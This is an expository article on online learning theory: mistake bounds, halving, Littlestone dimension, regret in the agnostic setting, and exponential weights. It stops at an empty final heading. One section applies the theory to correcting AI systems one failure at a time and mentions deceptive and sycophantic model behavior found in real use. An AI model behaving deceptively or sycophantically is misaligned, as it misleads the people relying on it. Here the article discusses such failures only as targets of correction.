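# Online learning when no hypothesis matches the target: why the guarantee is low regret and not a last mistake

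## The prediction game, the finite mistake bound and the assumption behind it

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies prediction one case at a time. A learner receives an input, predicts an answer, sees the right answer, and applies what it has learned to the next input. A spam filter works roughly like this, and so does a weather forecaster who sees the next day whether it rained. There is no separate training phase. The theory drops the usual statistical assumption that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Its guarantees hold for any sequence of inputs, including one an adversary has chosen to cause as many errors as possible.

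The best-known guarantee in online learning applies when at least one of the learner's available rules always gives the intended answer. A learner that is corrected after each error then makes only a limited number of errors, however long it runs. If no rule is always right, the guarantee is only that the learner can do about as well as the best available rule, which may itself keep making errors forever. This difference matters to anyone who plans to repair a system by correcting its mistakes as they appear.

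### The game and its terms

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, described the game in roughly the form that later work has kept. Each round has four steps:

1. An input arrives.
2. The learner predicts its label, yes or no.
3. The true label comes to light.
4. A wrong prediction costs one, a right prediction nothing.

The hypothesis class H is the set of input-to-output rules that the learner's guarantee refers to. The learner knows H in advance, and if H is finite, N is the number of rules in it. The target is the rule that gives the intended output on every input. A problem is realizable if some rule in H agrees with the target on every input that occurs. The agnostic setting does not assume realizability and allows arbitrary labels. H is misspecified if it does not contain the target. A problem can still be realizable when H is misspecified, if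 some rule in H differs from the target only on inputs that never occur.

A mistake bound is a finite limit on the learner's total errors, however long the interaction lasts. It implies termination, the state in which the learner has made its last mistake, but does not determine when the learner reaches it. As Littlestone pointed out, an adversary could repeat one input any number of times before moving on to inputs that the learner cannot yet handle. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 14*, describes a similar case in which the learner makes no errors in the first half of the rounds, because the examples are easy, and makes all its errors in the second half. A long run without mistakes is therefore poor evidence that the learner has reached termination.

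Where no mistake bound is available, the usual measure is regret. The best hypothesis in hindsight is the member of the class with the fewest errors on the sequence, and k is its number of errors. Regret is the learner's errors minus k over the same T rounds. If k is 3,000 after 8,000 rounds and the learner has erred 3,100 times, its regret is 100. A learner can therefore have low regret and still make many mistakes. The aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round tends to zero. Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, treats this as a relaxation of realizability, in which the labels no longer have to come from a hypothesis but the learner has to do nearly as well as the best one. In a realizable problem, k is zero and regret equals the number of mistakes.

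### Halving

Suppose H is finite, with N hypotheses, and the problem is realizable. An obvious strategy is to pick any hypothesis that fits all the labels so far, use it until it errs, and then pick another. Each error eliminates at least the hypothesis in use, so the learner makes at most N − 1 errors, which is a weak bound when H contains, say, a million hypotheses.

The halving algorithm does far better by using all the remaining hypotheses at once. It keeps the set V of hypotheses that fit every label so far, starting with the whole class. For each input, it predicts the label that the majority of V gives, breaking ties either way. After seeing the true label, it deletes from V every hypothesis that gave the other label.

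The proof of its mistake bound needs only two observations about the size of V.

- The learner predicts with the majority, so whenever it errs, at least half of V was wrong and goes. Correct predictions can only shrink V further. After M errors, V therefore has at most N/2^M members.
- The problem is realizable, so some hypothesis agrees with every label. The algorithm never deletes it, and V always has at least one member.

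Together these observations give 1 ≤ N/2^M, so 2^M ≤ N and M ≤ log2 N. With a million hypotheses, the algorithm now makes at most 19 errors. This bound holds for any order of inputs and any number of rounds. The algorithm guarantees the first observation, but the second depends on whether a hypothesis matches the target, which the algorithm cannot control.

### Eight thresholds

Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 8, and let the class contain eight threshold rules, "yes from c upward", one for each c from 1 to 8. The rule with c = 6 outputs no on 1 to 5 and yes on 6 to 8. Since log2 8 = 3, halving makes at most three mistakes.

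An adversary can force all three mistakes. Suppose the target is c = 8 and the learner predicts yes when the rules are tied. The first input is 4, on which the rules with c from 1 to 4 give yes and the other four give no. The learner predicts yes, but the label is no, which leaves the four rules with c from 5 to 8. Input 6 splits these two against two. The learner predicts yes and is wrong again, which leaves c = 7 and c = 8. Input 7 splits these, the learner makes its third mistake, and only c = 8 is left. Every later prediction is right. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than three mistakes, because the adversary can keep choosing inputs that split the remaining rules evenly and then contradict each prediction. Littlestone showed this with the mirror image of this class.

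If the target is instead "yes only on 4 and 5", the label yes on 5 eliminates every rule with c above 5, and the label no on 6 eliminates every rule with c of 6 or less, so no rules are left. (The label no on 8 would also eliminate all eight rules, since they all give yes there, but the labels on 5 and 6 together rule out a threshold at any value.) The first step of the halving proof still holds, because each error removes at least half of V. The second step fails because nothing now guarantees that V is non-empty. When V is empty, the inequality becomes 0 ≤ N/2^M, which is true for every M and so sets no limit on it. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes how, when no function in the pool fits all the labels, halving eventually eliminates the whole pool and has nothing left to predict with.

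How well could the learner do by settling on one threshold? If the eight inputs recur in turn, each rule makes the same errors on every pass:

| Threshold c | Inputs it gets wrong | Errors per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 4, 5, 8 | 3 |

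Two hypotheses, c = 4 and c = 8, tie for best, and each errs on 3 of every 8 inputs however long the game runs. In every 8 inputs, c = 4 gets both yes cases right but wrongly answers yes on three no cases, while c = 8 misses both yes cases and wrongly answers yes on one no case.

One crude patch for halving is to refill V with all eight rules whenever it empties. With the inputs in the order 1 to 8, the patched learner gets 1, 2 and 3 right, errs on 4, gets 5 right with the one rule it has left (c = 4), and errs on 6, which empties V. After the refill it errs on 7 and 8, which empties V again, so every later pass repeats the first. The learner makes four errors in every eight inputs and the best threshold makes three, so the learner's regret is T/8, which grows linearly with T. Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy lowers a hypothesis's weight after an error instead of deleting it. Its randomized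 form can achieve sublinear regret, still measured against the best threshold's three errors in eight.

The rule c = 4 matches the target on every input from 1 to 5. If 6, 7 and 8 had never come up, the mismatch would not have shown, and halving would eventually have stopped making mistakes.

### The Littlestone dimension

The number log2 N is only an upper limit, and for some classes it is very loose. Consider a different class of eight rules on the same eight inputs, where each rule says yes on exactly one input. Halving makes at most one mistake on this class. While three or more rules remain it predicts no, so a mistake means the correct answer was yes, which identifies the target. When two rules remain, a mistake eliminates one and leaves the target. Two classes of the same size can therefore have different worst-case numbers of mistakes, here three and one. The quantity that distinguishes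 them is defined using a tree.

Label the top node of a tree with an input, and let one branch leave it for the answer no and another for yes. Put a further input at the end of each branch, and so on down to some fixed depth. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis gives exactly the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension, d, is the depth of the deepest such tree. For the thresholds, a tree of depth 2 has input 4 at the top, input 6 under the answer no and input 2 under the answer yes:

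| Answer on the first input | Answer on the second input | Thresholds that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4: no | 6: no | c = 7, 8 |
| 4: no | 6: yes | c = 5, 6 |
| 4: yes | 2: no | c = 3, 4 |
| 4: yes | 2: yes | c = 1, 2 |

Every path has a rule that fits, so d is at least 2. Each path has two such rules, and one more input can separate each pair (7, 5, 3 and 1 respectively), which gives a tree of depth 3. A tree of depth 4 would need sixteen different rules, one for each of its paths, and there are only eight, so d = 3.

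Littlestone proved in 1988 that d is the best mistake bound that any deterministic learner can achieve in the realizable case. No such learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes, because an adversary can present the input at the top of the tree, wait for the prediction, declare the opposite label and follow that label's branch down to the next input. It can do this d times, and some hypothesis still fits every label it has declared.

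Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm gives the matching upper bound of d mistakes. It works like halving, but compares the two groups of surviving rules by their Littlestone dimension instead of their number, and predicts the label whose group has the larger dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of V, the set of surviving rules, by at least one. If it did not, both groups would have the same dimension as V, and joining their two trees under the current input would produce a tree one level deeper than V can shatter. After d mistakes the dimension is zero, so a single rule is left and the learner makes no more mistakes. Randomizing the predictions does not change much, because the expected number of mistakes can still be forced up to d/2, as Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz note in *Agnostic Online Learning*.

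This optimal learner does not have to follow any one hypothesis. In the "yes on one input only" class, halving begins by predicting no everywhere, which no rule in the class does. If a deterministic learner had to predict with a member of the class, an adversary could force seven mistakes by always asking about the one input on which the current rule gives yes. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, proved that randomized learners under this restriction can keep their expected mistakes to the order of d log T, which is a good guarantee but grows with the number of rounds, T.

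When the hypothesis class is infinite, realizability alone does not guarantee a mistake bound either. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, consider thresholds placed anywhere between 0 and 1. The adversary always asks about the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold, then gives the label opposite to the learner's prediction. After any number of rounds, some threshold fits every label, yet the learner has been wrong each time. This class has infinite d. Guaranteeing that the mistakes end against every adversary requires both a realizable problem and a finite d.

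The natural repair for a misspecified class is to enlarge it, and the dimension also measures how many more mistakes this allows in the worst case. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, computed d exactly for the class of all intervals. On eight inputs there are 37 intervals, including the empty one, and d is 4. The class contains all eight thresholds and also "yes only on 4 and 5", so enlarging the class to include that target restores the guarantee that mistakes will end, and adds only one mistake to the worst case. But this repair requires knowing that the target is an interval; a target such as "yes only on 2 and 7" would break the guarantee again. The class of all 256 possible yes/no patterns always contains the target, but its dimension is 8. The learner may err once on every input, since a correction on one carries no information about any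 other, so with an unlimited supply of inputs there is no finite mistake bound.

### Correcting AI systems one failure at a time

AI developers often work like the learner in this game, finding a failure and then training it away. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search ChatGPT conversations for misbehavior that nobody had tested for, since some failures appear only when a model meets the full range of real use. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes AI agents that devise further training against one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the model without this training on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized. This is good evidence that a given failure can be corrected, but the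 claim that the corrections will one day end rests on realizability, the assumption that something the training can reach gives the intended output on every input that comes up. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this condition explicitly for a learner that sees only examples of correct answers, as in the supervised fine-tuning of language models. The paper's algorithm makes at most log2 |R| mistakes, provided that the function determining which answers are correct belongs to a known finite class R. If R consists of transformers (the networks behind language models) with 32-bit parameters, the bound can be as large as 32 mistakes per parameter, or 32 billion for a billion parameters. Even if realizability holds, this bound could allow the last mistake to come very late, and whether the intended behavior of a language model belongs to such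 a class is an open question.

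## Two constant predictions: why no learner can promise a last mistake

Halving failed on the target "yes only on 4 and 5" partly because it deletes hypotheses for good, but no algorithm can guarantee a last mistake when the target may lie outside the class. A much smaller class H, containing only the rules "always yes" and "always no", is enough to show this. The inputs no longer matter, and the learner is just guessing the next label in a sequence of yeses and nos. If the problem is realizable, all the labels are the same, and a learner that repeats the previous label makes at most one mistake. The Littlestone dimension is 1, the smallest value at which there is anything to learn.

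Once both labels have occurred, neither constant rule fits them all. The better rule predicts the more common label, so k is the count of the rarer label and is at most T/2.

### Cover's argument

In 1965 Thomas Cover showed that an adversary who can anticipate a learner's predictions can force its regret to grow linearly, even when the class contains only two constant predictions. *Agnostic Online learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) gives a short version of the argument. In each round the adversary waits for the prediction and declares the opposite label. After T rounds the learner has made T errors, while the better of the two constants has made at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. The argument assumes nothing else about the learner, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this regret.

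Suppose a learner predicts whichever label has been more common so far, and predicts yes when the counts are tied. It starts with yes, so the adversary declares no. It then predicts no, so the adversary declares yes, which ties the counts again. The labels keep alternating, so the learner errs in every round, while each constant prediction is wrong in half of them. Rakhlin and Li (2015) point out in *Prediction of Individual Sequences* that if the labels were instead independent draws with a fixed chance of yes, the same learner's error rate would approach that of the better constant.

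The adversary in this example does not have to wait for the predictions. Anyone who knows a deterministic rule can work out its predictions in advance, and so can write down the whole sequence no, yes, no, yes before the game begins.

A deterministic learner can make twice as many mistakes as the better constant, even when that constant is fairly good. Suppose the adversary contradicts the learner for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, then always gives the label that was more common in those rounds. The better constant errs at most 2,500 times, but the learner errs at least 5,000 times. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, stress that this factor of two is significant because an error rate of 25% is useful, while anyone can get 50% by guessing.

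### Fixing the label first and tossing a coin

Sublinear regret becomes possible if the learner randomizes its predictions and the adversary has to fix each label before seeing the prediction.

Fixing the labels early does not protect a deterministic learner, as the alternating sequence shows. Randomizing alone does not help if the adversary can still choose the label after the random draw, as Shalev-Shwartz points out in the 2012 survey. The same is true in the children's game of matching pennies, where a player always wins if they see the other penny first or can predict it from a known rule.

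With both changes in place, the adversary may know the learner's strategy and the results of all earlier coin tosses, but not the current round's toss. If the learner predicts yes with probability p, its expected number of errors in that round is 1 − p when the label is yes and p when the label is no. Regret now means expected regret, averaged over the learner's coin tosses.

A learner that tosses a fair coin in every round makes T/2 errors in expectation on any sequence, which is already half of what Cover's adversary could force. But its regret is still T/2 if every label is yes, because "always yes" then makes no errors. The learner has to favor the label that is ahead, and the difficulty is choosing how strongly. Always predicting that label is the majority rule, which fails. Predicting yes with probability equal to the share of yeses so far also fails, according to Sridharan's lecture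 slides on this problem. If 30% of the labels are yes, in a well-mixed order, this learner errs on about 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of rounds. "Always no" errs on 30%, so the regret is about 0.12T, which is still linear.

How far the learner should lean toward the leading constant depends on how many rounds are left. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, showed that the optimal learner follows each constant with the probability that it would finish ahead if all the remaining labels were fair coin tosses. Suppose that yes is ahead by 50 in a game of 10,000 rounds. With 9,950 rounds left, the lead could easily disappear, and the learner predicts yes with a probability of about 69%. With the same lead and 2,500 rounds left, the probability is about 84%, and with 100 left it is practically 100%. The learner uses the coin tosses only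 to set this probability, and the guarantee holds for any labels that the adversary fixes in the permitted way.

In a game of two rounds, the optimal learner tosses a fair coin in round one and predicts the first round's label in round two. If the two labels agree, the learner makes half an error on average and the better constant makes none. If they differ, the learner makes one and a half errors on average and each constant makes one. The expected regret is therefore one half on all four possible label sequences.

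For longer games, Cover found a learner whose regret over T rounds is at most √(T/2π) + 1/2 (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022, *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*). For T = 10,000, that limits regret to about 40 errors, compared with the 5,000 or more that Cover's adversary forces when it can anticipate the predictions. This learner must be given T in advance. The same paper cites an optimal method that does not need T, and its regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 65.

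### Why some regret remains

No randomized learner can guarantee zero regret, or even regret below some fixed number. The proof uses labels chosen by fair coin flips.

When each label is an independent fair coin toss, the learner is wrong with probability 1/2 in every round, whatever it does, so its expected number of errors over T rounds is T/2. The same is true of each constant prediction if it is chosen beforehand. But regret compares the learner with whichever constant turns out better, and on average that one makes slightly fewer than T/2 errors by luck. In 10,000 tosses, the number of yeses has a standard deviation of 50, and its average distance from 5,000 is about 40. If there are 5,040 yeses, for example, "always yes" makes only 4,960 errors. The learner's average regret is therefore about 40.

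The same bound holds without random labels. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so for any learner at least one sequence produces a regret of about 40 or more. An adversary who knows the learner's strategy can find such a sequence and fix it before the game starts.

*On Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 1998) bounds the best achievable regret for every T. It lies between √(T/8) and (√T)/2, which are about 35 and 50 for T = 10,000. As T grows, it approaches √(T/(2π)), or about 0.399√T, the value Cover had found. Ben-David and colleagues used a similar coin-tossing argument to prove a corresponding lower bound of √(dT/8) for larger classes.

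So the best achievable regret for 10,000 rounds is about 40, and the optimal learner incurs that amount on every sequence, including the easy ones. This follows from another result in Cover's 1965 paper, which Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016), in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification*, explain. One can prescribe in advance how many errors a learner should expect on each possible sequence, and a learner that meets the prescription exactly will exist under two conditions:

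- The prescribed numbers average T/2 over all 2^T sequences.
- Changing a single label changes the prescribed number by at most one.

Setting the expected number of errors at k plus about 40 for every sequence satisfies both conditions. On a sequence of 10,000 yeses, this learner therefore makes about 40 errors in expectation, where halving would make at most one. It makes the extra errors because it must also handle labels that fit neither constant.

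### Regret per round vanishes and errors do not

With fair-coin labels, the expected values develop as follows:

| Rounds T | Learner's errors | Better constant's errors | Regret | Regret per round | Learner's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,960 | 40 | 0.004 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 499,601 | 399 | 0.0004 | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 49,996,011 | 3,989 | 0.00004 | 50% |

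The learner is wrong half the time however long it runs, so its errors grow in proportion to T. Regret also grows without limit, but only in proportion to √T. Regret per round therefore tends to zero as 1/√T, which still counts as success by the usual standard of the agnostic setting.

No learner can stop making mistakes on such labels either, whether or not it randomizes. At any point in the game, its chance of getting the next 20 predictions right is about one in a million, and its chance of never making another mistake is zero.

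Fair-coin labels are the extreme case. If 30% of the labels are yes, the optimal learner makes about 3,040 errors on average in 10,000 rounds. As the game gets longer, its error rate tends to 30% if the share of yeses stays the same.

Mistakes can still end in a misspecified class if the best hypothesis stops making them. Filmus and colleagues calculated the lowest worst-case expected number of mistakes a learner can achieve with two constant predictions when it knows in advance that the better one will make at most k mistakes, however long the game lasts. That number is k + (k + 1/2) × C(2k, k)/4^k, where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. For larger k it is close to k + √(k/π).

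| Limit on the better constant's errors, k | Learner's expected errors | Excess over k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 11.85 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 105.7 | 5.7 |
| 5,000 | 5,039.9 | 39.9 |

All these totals are finite, so the learner's mistakes eventually stop. If k keeps growing with T, no such total exists. Whether the learner's mistakes stop therefore depends on whether the best hypothesis stops making errors.

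A different class might contain a better hypothesis. Rakhlin and Sridharan point out that every algorithm, averaged over all possible label sequences, is wrong exactly half the time, so an algorithm that does well on some sequences must do worse on others. But real sequences usually have some structure, which an algorithm may be able to exploit. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines at Bell Labs that played matching pennies against people. By some accounts the machines guessed untrained players' choices more than half the time, because people are bad at producing random sequences.

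Regret against two constants is not enough to determine whether the labels follow a pattern that other rules could predict. Suppose the labels alternate for 10,000 rounds. The optimal learner for the two constants makes about 5,040 errors in expectation, a regret of 40. If the input is the round number and we add the rules "yes on odd rounds" and "yes on even rounds" to the class, the problem becomes realizable, and halving makes at most two mistakes. Adding these rules would not help with fair-coin labels, and the same may be true when labels vary because human raters disagree. But the learner for the two constants has the same regret, about 40, whether the labels alternate or come from a fair coin.

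## A pool of hypotheses that all err: how weighting replaces elimination

When the class contains only two hypotheses, each of which always predicts the same label, the optimal learner can choose its prediction probabilities by treating the remaining labels as coin tosses. That calculation soon becomes unwieldy for larger classes, but Littlestone and Warmuth's modification of the halving algorithm does nearly as well. It lowers a hypothesis's weight after a mistake instead of deleting it, so the pool never becomes empty, even if every hypothesis keeps erring.

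### Halving the weights

Hsu (2020), in *Notes for COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017*, gives a simple version of weighting. Each of the N hypotheses starts with weight 1, the learner predicts the label with more total weight behind it, and each hypothesis that errs loses half its weight. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong label, and half of that is removed, so at most three quarters of the total remains. After M errors, the total is therefore at most N × (3/4)^M. The total is also at least 2^−k, the weight of the best hypothesis after its k errors. Combining the two bounds gives M ≤ (k + log2 N)/log2(4/3), or about 2.41 × (k + log2 N).

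This proof is the same as the one for halving, except that the lower bound on the total weight is no longer fixed at 1. It shrinks each time the best hypothesis errs but always stays above zero.

The bound is good when k, the number of errors the best hypothesis makes, is small. With a million hypotheses, the best of which errs twice, the learner makes at most 52 errors. But Hsu points out that once the best hypothesis errs in more than about 21% of rounds, the bound exceeds the number of errors expected from random guessing.

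The eight thresholds with the target "yes only on 4 and 5" are well past that point, since the best thresholds, c = 4 and c = 8, err on 3 of every 8 inputs. Suppose the inputs 1 to 8 recur in order. The two best thresholds start each pass with equal weights. They disagree on input 4, and the votes of the lighter thresholds make the learner answer no, which is wrong. By input 6, c = 8 has erred twice in this pass and c = 4 not at all, so the learner follows c = 4 and errs on 6 and 7. On 8 every threshold is wrong. The learner therefore errs four times per pass, as halving did when it refilled its empty pool, and its regret is again T/8. Cutting the weights more gently can help on a particular sequence, but Cover's argument applies to every deterministic learner, so the next step is to randomize.

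### The exponential-weights algorithm

The randomized method has four steps:

1. Give each of the N hypotheses weight 1.
2. When an input arrives, compute p, the share of the total weight that belongs to hypotheses predicting yes.
3. Predict yes with probability p.
4. When the label arrives, multiply the weight of every hypothesis that was wrong by e^−η, and go back to step 2.

The learning rate η is positive. A hypothesis that has erred L times has weight e^(−ηL), so η = ln 2 halves the weight at each error. Step 3 amounts to drawing one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weights, and following it for that round. The learner's chance of erring in a round is therefore the share of the weight on hypotheses that are wrong in that round. As before, the adversary must fix the label before the draw.

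The proof again tracks the total weight. Let q be the share of the weight on wrong hypotheses in some round. That share shrinks by the factor e^−η and the rest stays as it was, so the round multiplies the total by 1 − q + qe^−η. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) uses an inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma to limit the logarithm of this factor:

ln(1 − q + qe^−η) ≤ −ηq + η²/8.

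Now add up all T rounds. The values of q sum to the learner's expected number of errors, E. The total weight starts at N and ends no lower than e^(−ηk), the weight of the best hypothesis. Taking logarithms,

−ηk ≤ ln N − ηE + η²T/8, and so E ≤ k + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The sum of the last two terms bounds the regret, and raising η shrinks one term and grows the other. A small η removes weight from poor hypotheses slowly, while a large η can take too much weight from a good hypothesis after a few unlucky rounds. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the two terms are equal, and the regret is then at most √((T ln N)/2). The bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm, so going from eight hypotheses to a million multiplies the bound by about 2.6.

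This choice of η requires knowing T. A learner that does not know T can restart with a new η at the start of each period, making each period twice as long as the last, which multiplies the bound by about 3.4. According to *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, letting η shrink as √(8 ln N / t), where t is the current round, multiplies the bound by only about 2.

A learner that knows a limit on k can often do better. The factor 1 − q + qe^−η equals 1 − q(1 − e^−η), which is at most e raised to the power −q(1 − e^−η). Using this estimate instead of Hoeffding's lemma gives

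E ≤ (ηk + ln N)/(1 − e^−η),

in which T does not appear. Ben-David and colleagues set η = ln(1 + √(2 ln N / k)), which gives E ≤ k + √(2k ln N) + ln N. This second bound is the better one when k is below roughly a quarter of T. If the best of eight hypotheses errs 30 times in 8,000 rounds, it limits the learner to about 43 errors in expectation, while the first bound allows 121.

### The eight thresholds over 8,000 rounds

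For N = 8 and T = 8,000, the best learning rate is about 0.046, so each error reduces a hypothesis's weight by about 4.5%. The best threshold makes 3,000 errors. The regret bound is √(8,000 × 2.08 / 2), or about 91, so the learner's expected number of errors is at most about 3,091.

With the inputs in order, a direct calculation gives about 3,053 errors. About 30 of the extra errors come early, while the six poorer thresholds are losing their weight. The other 23 or so build up slowly over the thousand passes, because the weight shifts slightly between c = 4 and c = 8 within each pass and tends to favor the wrong one.

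| Learner | Errors in 8,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Best single threshold | 3,000 |
| Halving, refilled whenever the pool is empty | 4,000 |
| Weighted majority, halving the weights | 4,000 |
| Exponential weights, in expectation | about 3,053 |
| Remembering the last label of each input | at most 8 |

The last row shows that a regret bound can be of little use when the hypothesis class is poor. A learner that only remembers labels is in effect using the class of all 256 patterns, which contains the target. The exponential-weights learner can only mix the predictions of thresholds. All eight thresholds predict yes on input 8, so the learner errs all thousand times 8 comes up, however the weights are adjusted.

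Over 80,000 rounds, the best threshold errs 30,000 times, and the bound on the learner's mistakes rises to about 30,288. The bound on regret per round falls from 0.011 to 0.004, and the learner's error rate approaches three in eight.

If the target were a threshold, the exponential-weights learner, with η still set for 8,000 rounds, could make up to about 47 errors, compared with up to three for halving. It would also eventually stop making errors, because the bound that omits T applies with k = 0.

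### Infinite classes

The bounds so far contain ln N, so they are useless for an infinite class. But the proof only requires each of the N sources of predictions, called experts, to make a prediction in every round. The experts don't have to be fixed rules. Ben-David and colleagues found a finite pool of experts that can stand in for an infinite class, provided the class has finite Littlestone dimension d.

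Each expert has a list of at most d rounds and runs its own copy of Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm. The expert reverses the copy's prediction on the listed rounds and repeats it on all others. In every round, it gives the copy the expert's prediction as if that were the true label. The real labels affect only the expert's weight, not its predictions.

For every hypothesis, some expert in this pool makes the same predictions. If a hypothesis h supplied all the labels for the same inputs, the game would be realizable, and the Standard Optimal Algorithm would err in at most d rounds. The expert whose list consists of those rounds gives h's answer in round one. Its copy of the algorithm then receives the label h would have supplied, so the expert also gives h's answer in round two, and so on to the end. One expert therefore matches the best hypothesis, so low regret against the experts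 means low regret against the class.

The finite mistake bound is therefore still useful in a misspecified problem, because it guarantees that a list of d rounds is enough to describe how any hypothesis behaves on T inputs. There are at most about T^d such lists. The logarithm of that number is about d ln T, and substituting it for ln N gives a regret of at most about √((dT ln T)/2).

Infinitely many rules predict yes on exactly one whole number, but the class of these rules has d = 1. The algorithm inside each expert predicts no until it has met a yes, so an expert with an empty list always predicts no. An expert whose list contains only round 50 predicts no for 49 rounds, yes in round 50, and after that yes only when the input from round 50 returns. For 10,000 rounds there are 10,001 experts, and the regret is at most about 215. If the target is "yes only on 2 and 7" and each of the two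 appears 1,000 times, the best rule errs 1,000 times and the learner errs at most about 1,215 times in expectation.

The reversal trick works because there are only two labels. With more, knowing that a prediction is wrong does not reveal which label is right. This matters for language models, where the labels may be all the words of a vocabulary. Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence*, solved the problem by letting each expert learn from the real labels in at most d rounds, fixed in advance. One of these experts learns only from rounds the best hypothesis gets right. Those rounds form a realizable problem, so this expert errs on at most d of them. Even if it also errs on every round the best hypothesis gets wrong, it makes at most d more errors than the best hypothesis. Sublinear regret is therefore possible whenever d is finite, even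 with infinitely many labels.

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply the theory to hypotheses that generate text as language models do, repeatedly choosing a symbol and appending it to the text. The last of M symbols is the answer, and only errors in the answer count. Let d be the dimension of the class of next-symbol rules. If one of these rules produces every answer and the learner sees the whole correct text after each round, it can make at most d mistakes, however large M is, because it can locate its rule's error at the first symbol where its own text differs from the correct one. If the learner sees only the answers, the number of mistakes can grow with the logarithm of M. When no rule in the class produces every answer, the regret from learning on answers alone over T rounds is at most of the order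 of √(Td log M). Lengthening the hidden reasoning from a thousand symbols to a million raises that bound by only about 40%, but regret is measured against the best next-symbol rule in the class, which may itself often give wrong answers.

### How much regret is unavoidable

No learner can do much better than these bounds. The proof by Ben-David and colleagues repeats the coin-flip argument from the two-constant case d times in succession:

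- Take a tree of depth d that the class shatters, and divide the T rounds into d equal blocks.
- In the first block, present the tree's top input in every round and toss a fair coin for each label.
- At the end of the block, follow the branch for the label that came up more often, and use the input found there for the next block.

Any learner errs T/2 times in expectation. Because the class shatters the tree, some hypothesis gives the more frequent label in every block. In a block of n tosses, the count of that label exceeds n/2 by at least √(n/8) on average. With n = T/d, the regret over all d blocks is at least √(dT/8). For the eight thresholds and 9,000 rounds, the adversary presents input 4, then 2 or 6, then an odd input, for 3,000 rounds each, and forces a regret of at least 58. The upper bound for the same game is about 97.

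The main question the 2009 paper left open was how to close the gap, for infinite classes, between the lower bound of order √(dT) and the upper bound of order √(dT ln T). *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed the logarithm from the upper bound, showing that the best achievable regret is of order √(dT).

Alon and colleagues reached their regret bound by studying a sampling problem. Someone keeps a random sample of a stream, while an adversary sees which items were kept and chooses the next ones. For every set in a given family, the share of the sample that belongs to the set should be close to the share of the stream that does. Alon and colleagues proved that a sample of limited size can achieve this exactly when the family's Littlestone dimension d is finite. A sample of order d/ε², plus a term for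 the permitted chance of failure, is enough to keep the error within ε for every set. The same quantity limits both the sampling error and regret, so bounding it without the logarithm solved both problems.

Dropping realizability doesn't change which classes are learnable. A learner can guarantee sublinear regret for exactly those classes that have a finite mistake bound in the realizable case.

### The cost of computing the predictions

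These results show what a learner with unlimited computing power could achieve. For the eight thresholds and 8,000 rounds, the pool built from lists of at most three rounds has about 85 billion experts, and each must repeatedly calculate Littlestone dimensions. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) note in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* that even approximating this dimension is intractable in general. They also note that for some classes of finite dimension, no program can carry out the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

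The paper studies learners that can only check whether any hypothesis in the class fits a given list of labeled inputs. Its method runs this check on each expert's predictions as they accumulate and drops the expert once no hypothesis fits them. For example, it drops an expert that predicts no on some input and later yes on the same input, since no hypothesis could do that. The number of surviving label histories depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class produces every possible pattern of labels. The VC dimension is never larger than d and can be far smaller. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold gives yes on a smaller number and no on a larger one. The eight thresholds can produce only eight different label histories, so the 85 billion experts reduce to eight.

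In general, the number of queries falls from T raised to a power that is exponential in d to about T raised to the VC dimension plus one. This is still many queries for a rich class, and the regret of the learner that makes fewer queries contains a factor exponential in d. Attias and colleagues also proved that if a learner makes only Q queries, with Q growing more slowly than √T, its regret can be of order T/Q, even for simple classes with d = 1 and even if each query returns the best-fitting hypothesis. With a fixed number of queries, that regret grows linearly with T.

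### Bounds that depend on the best hypothesis's errors

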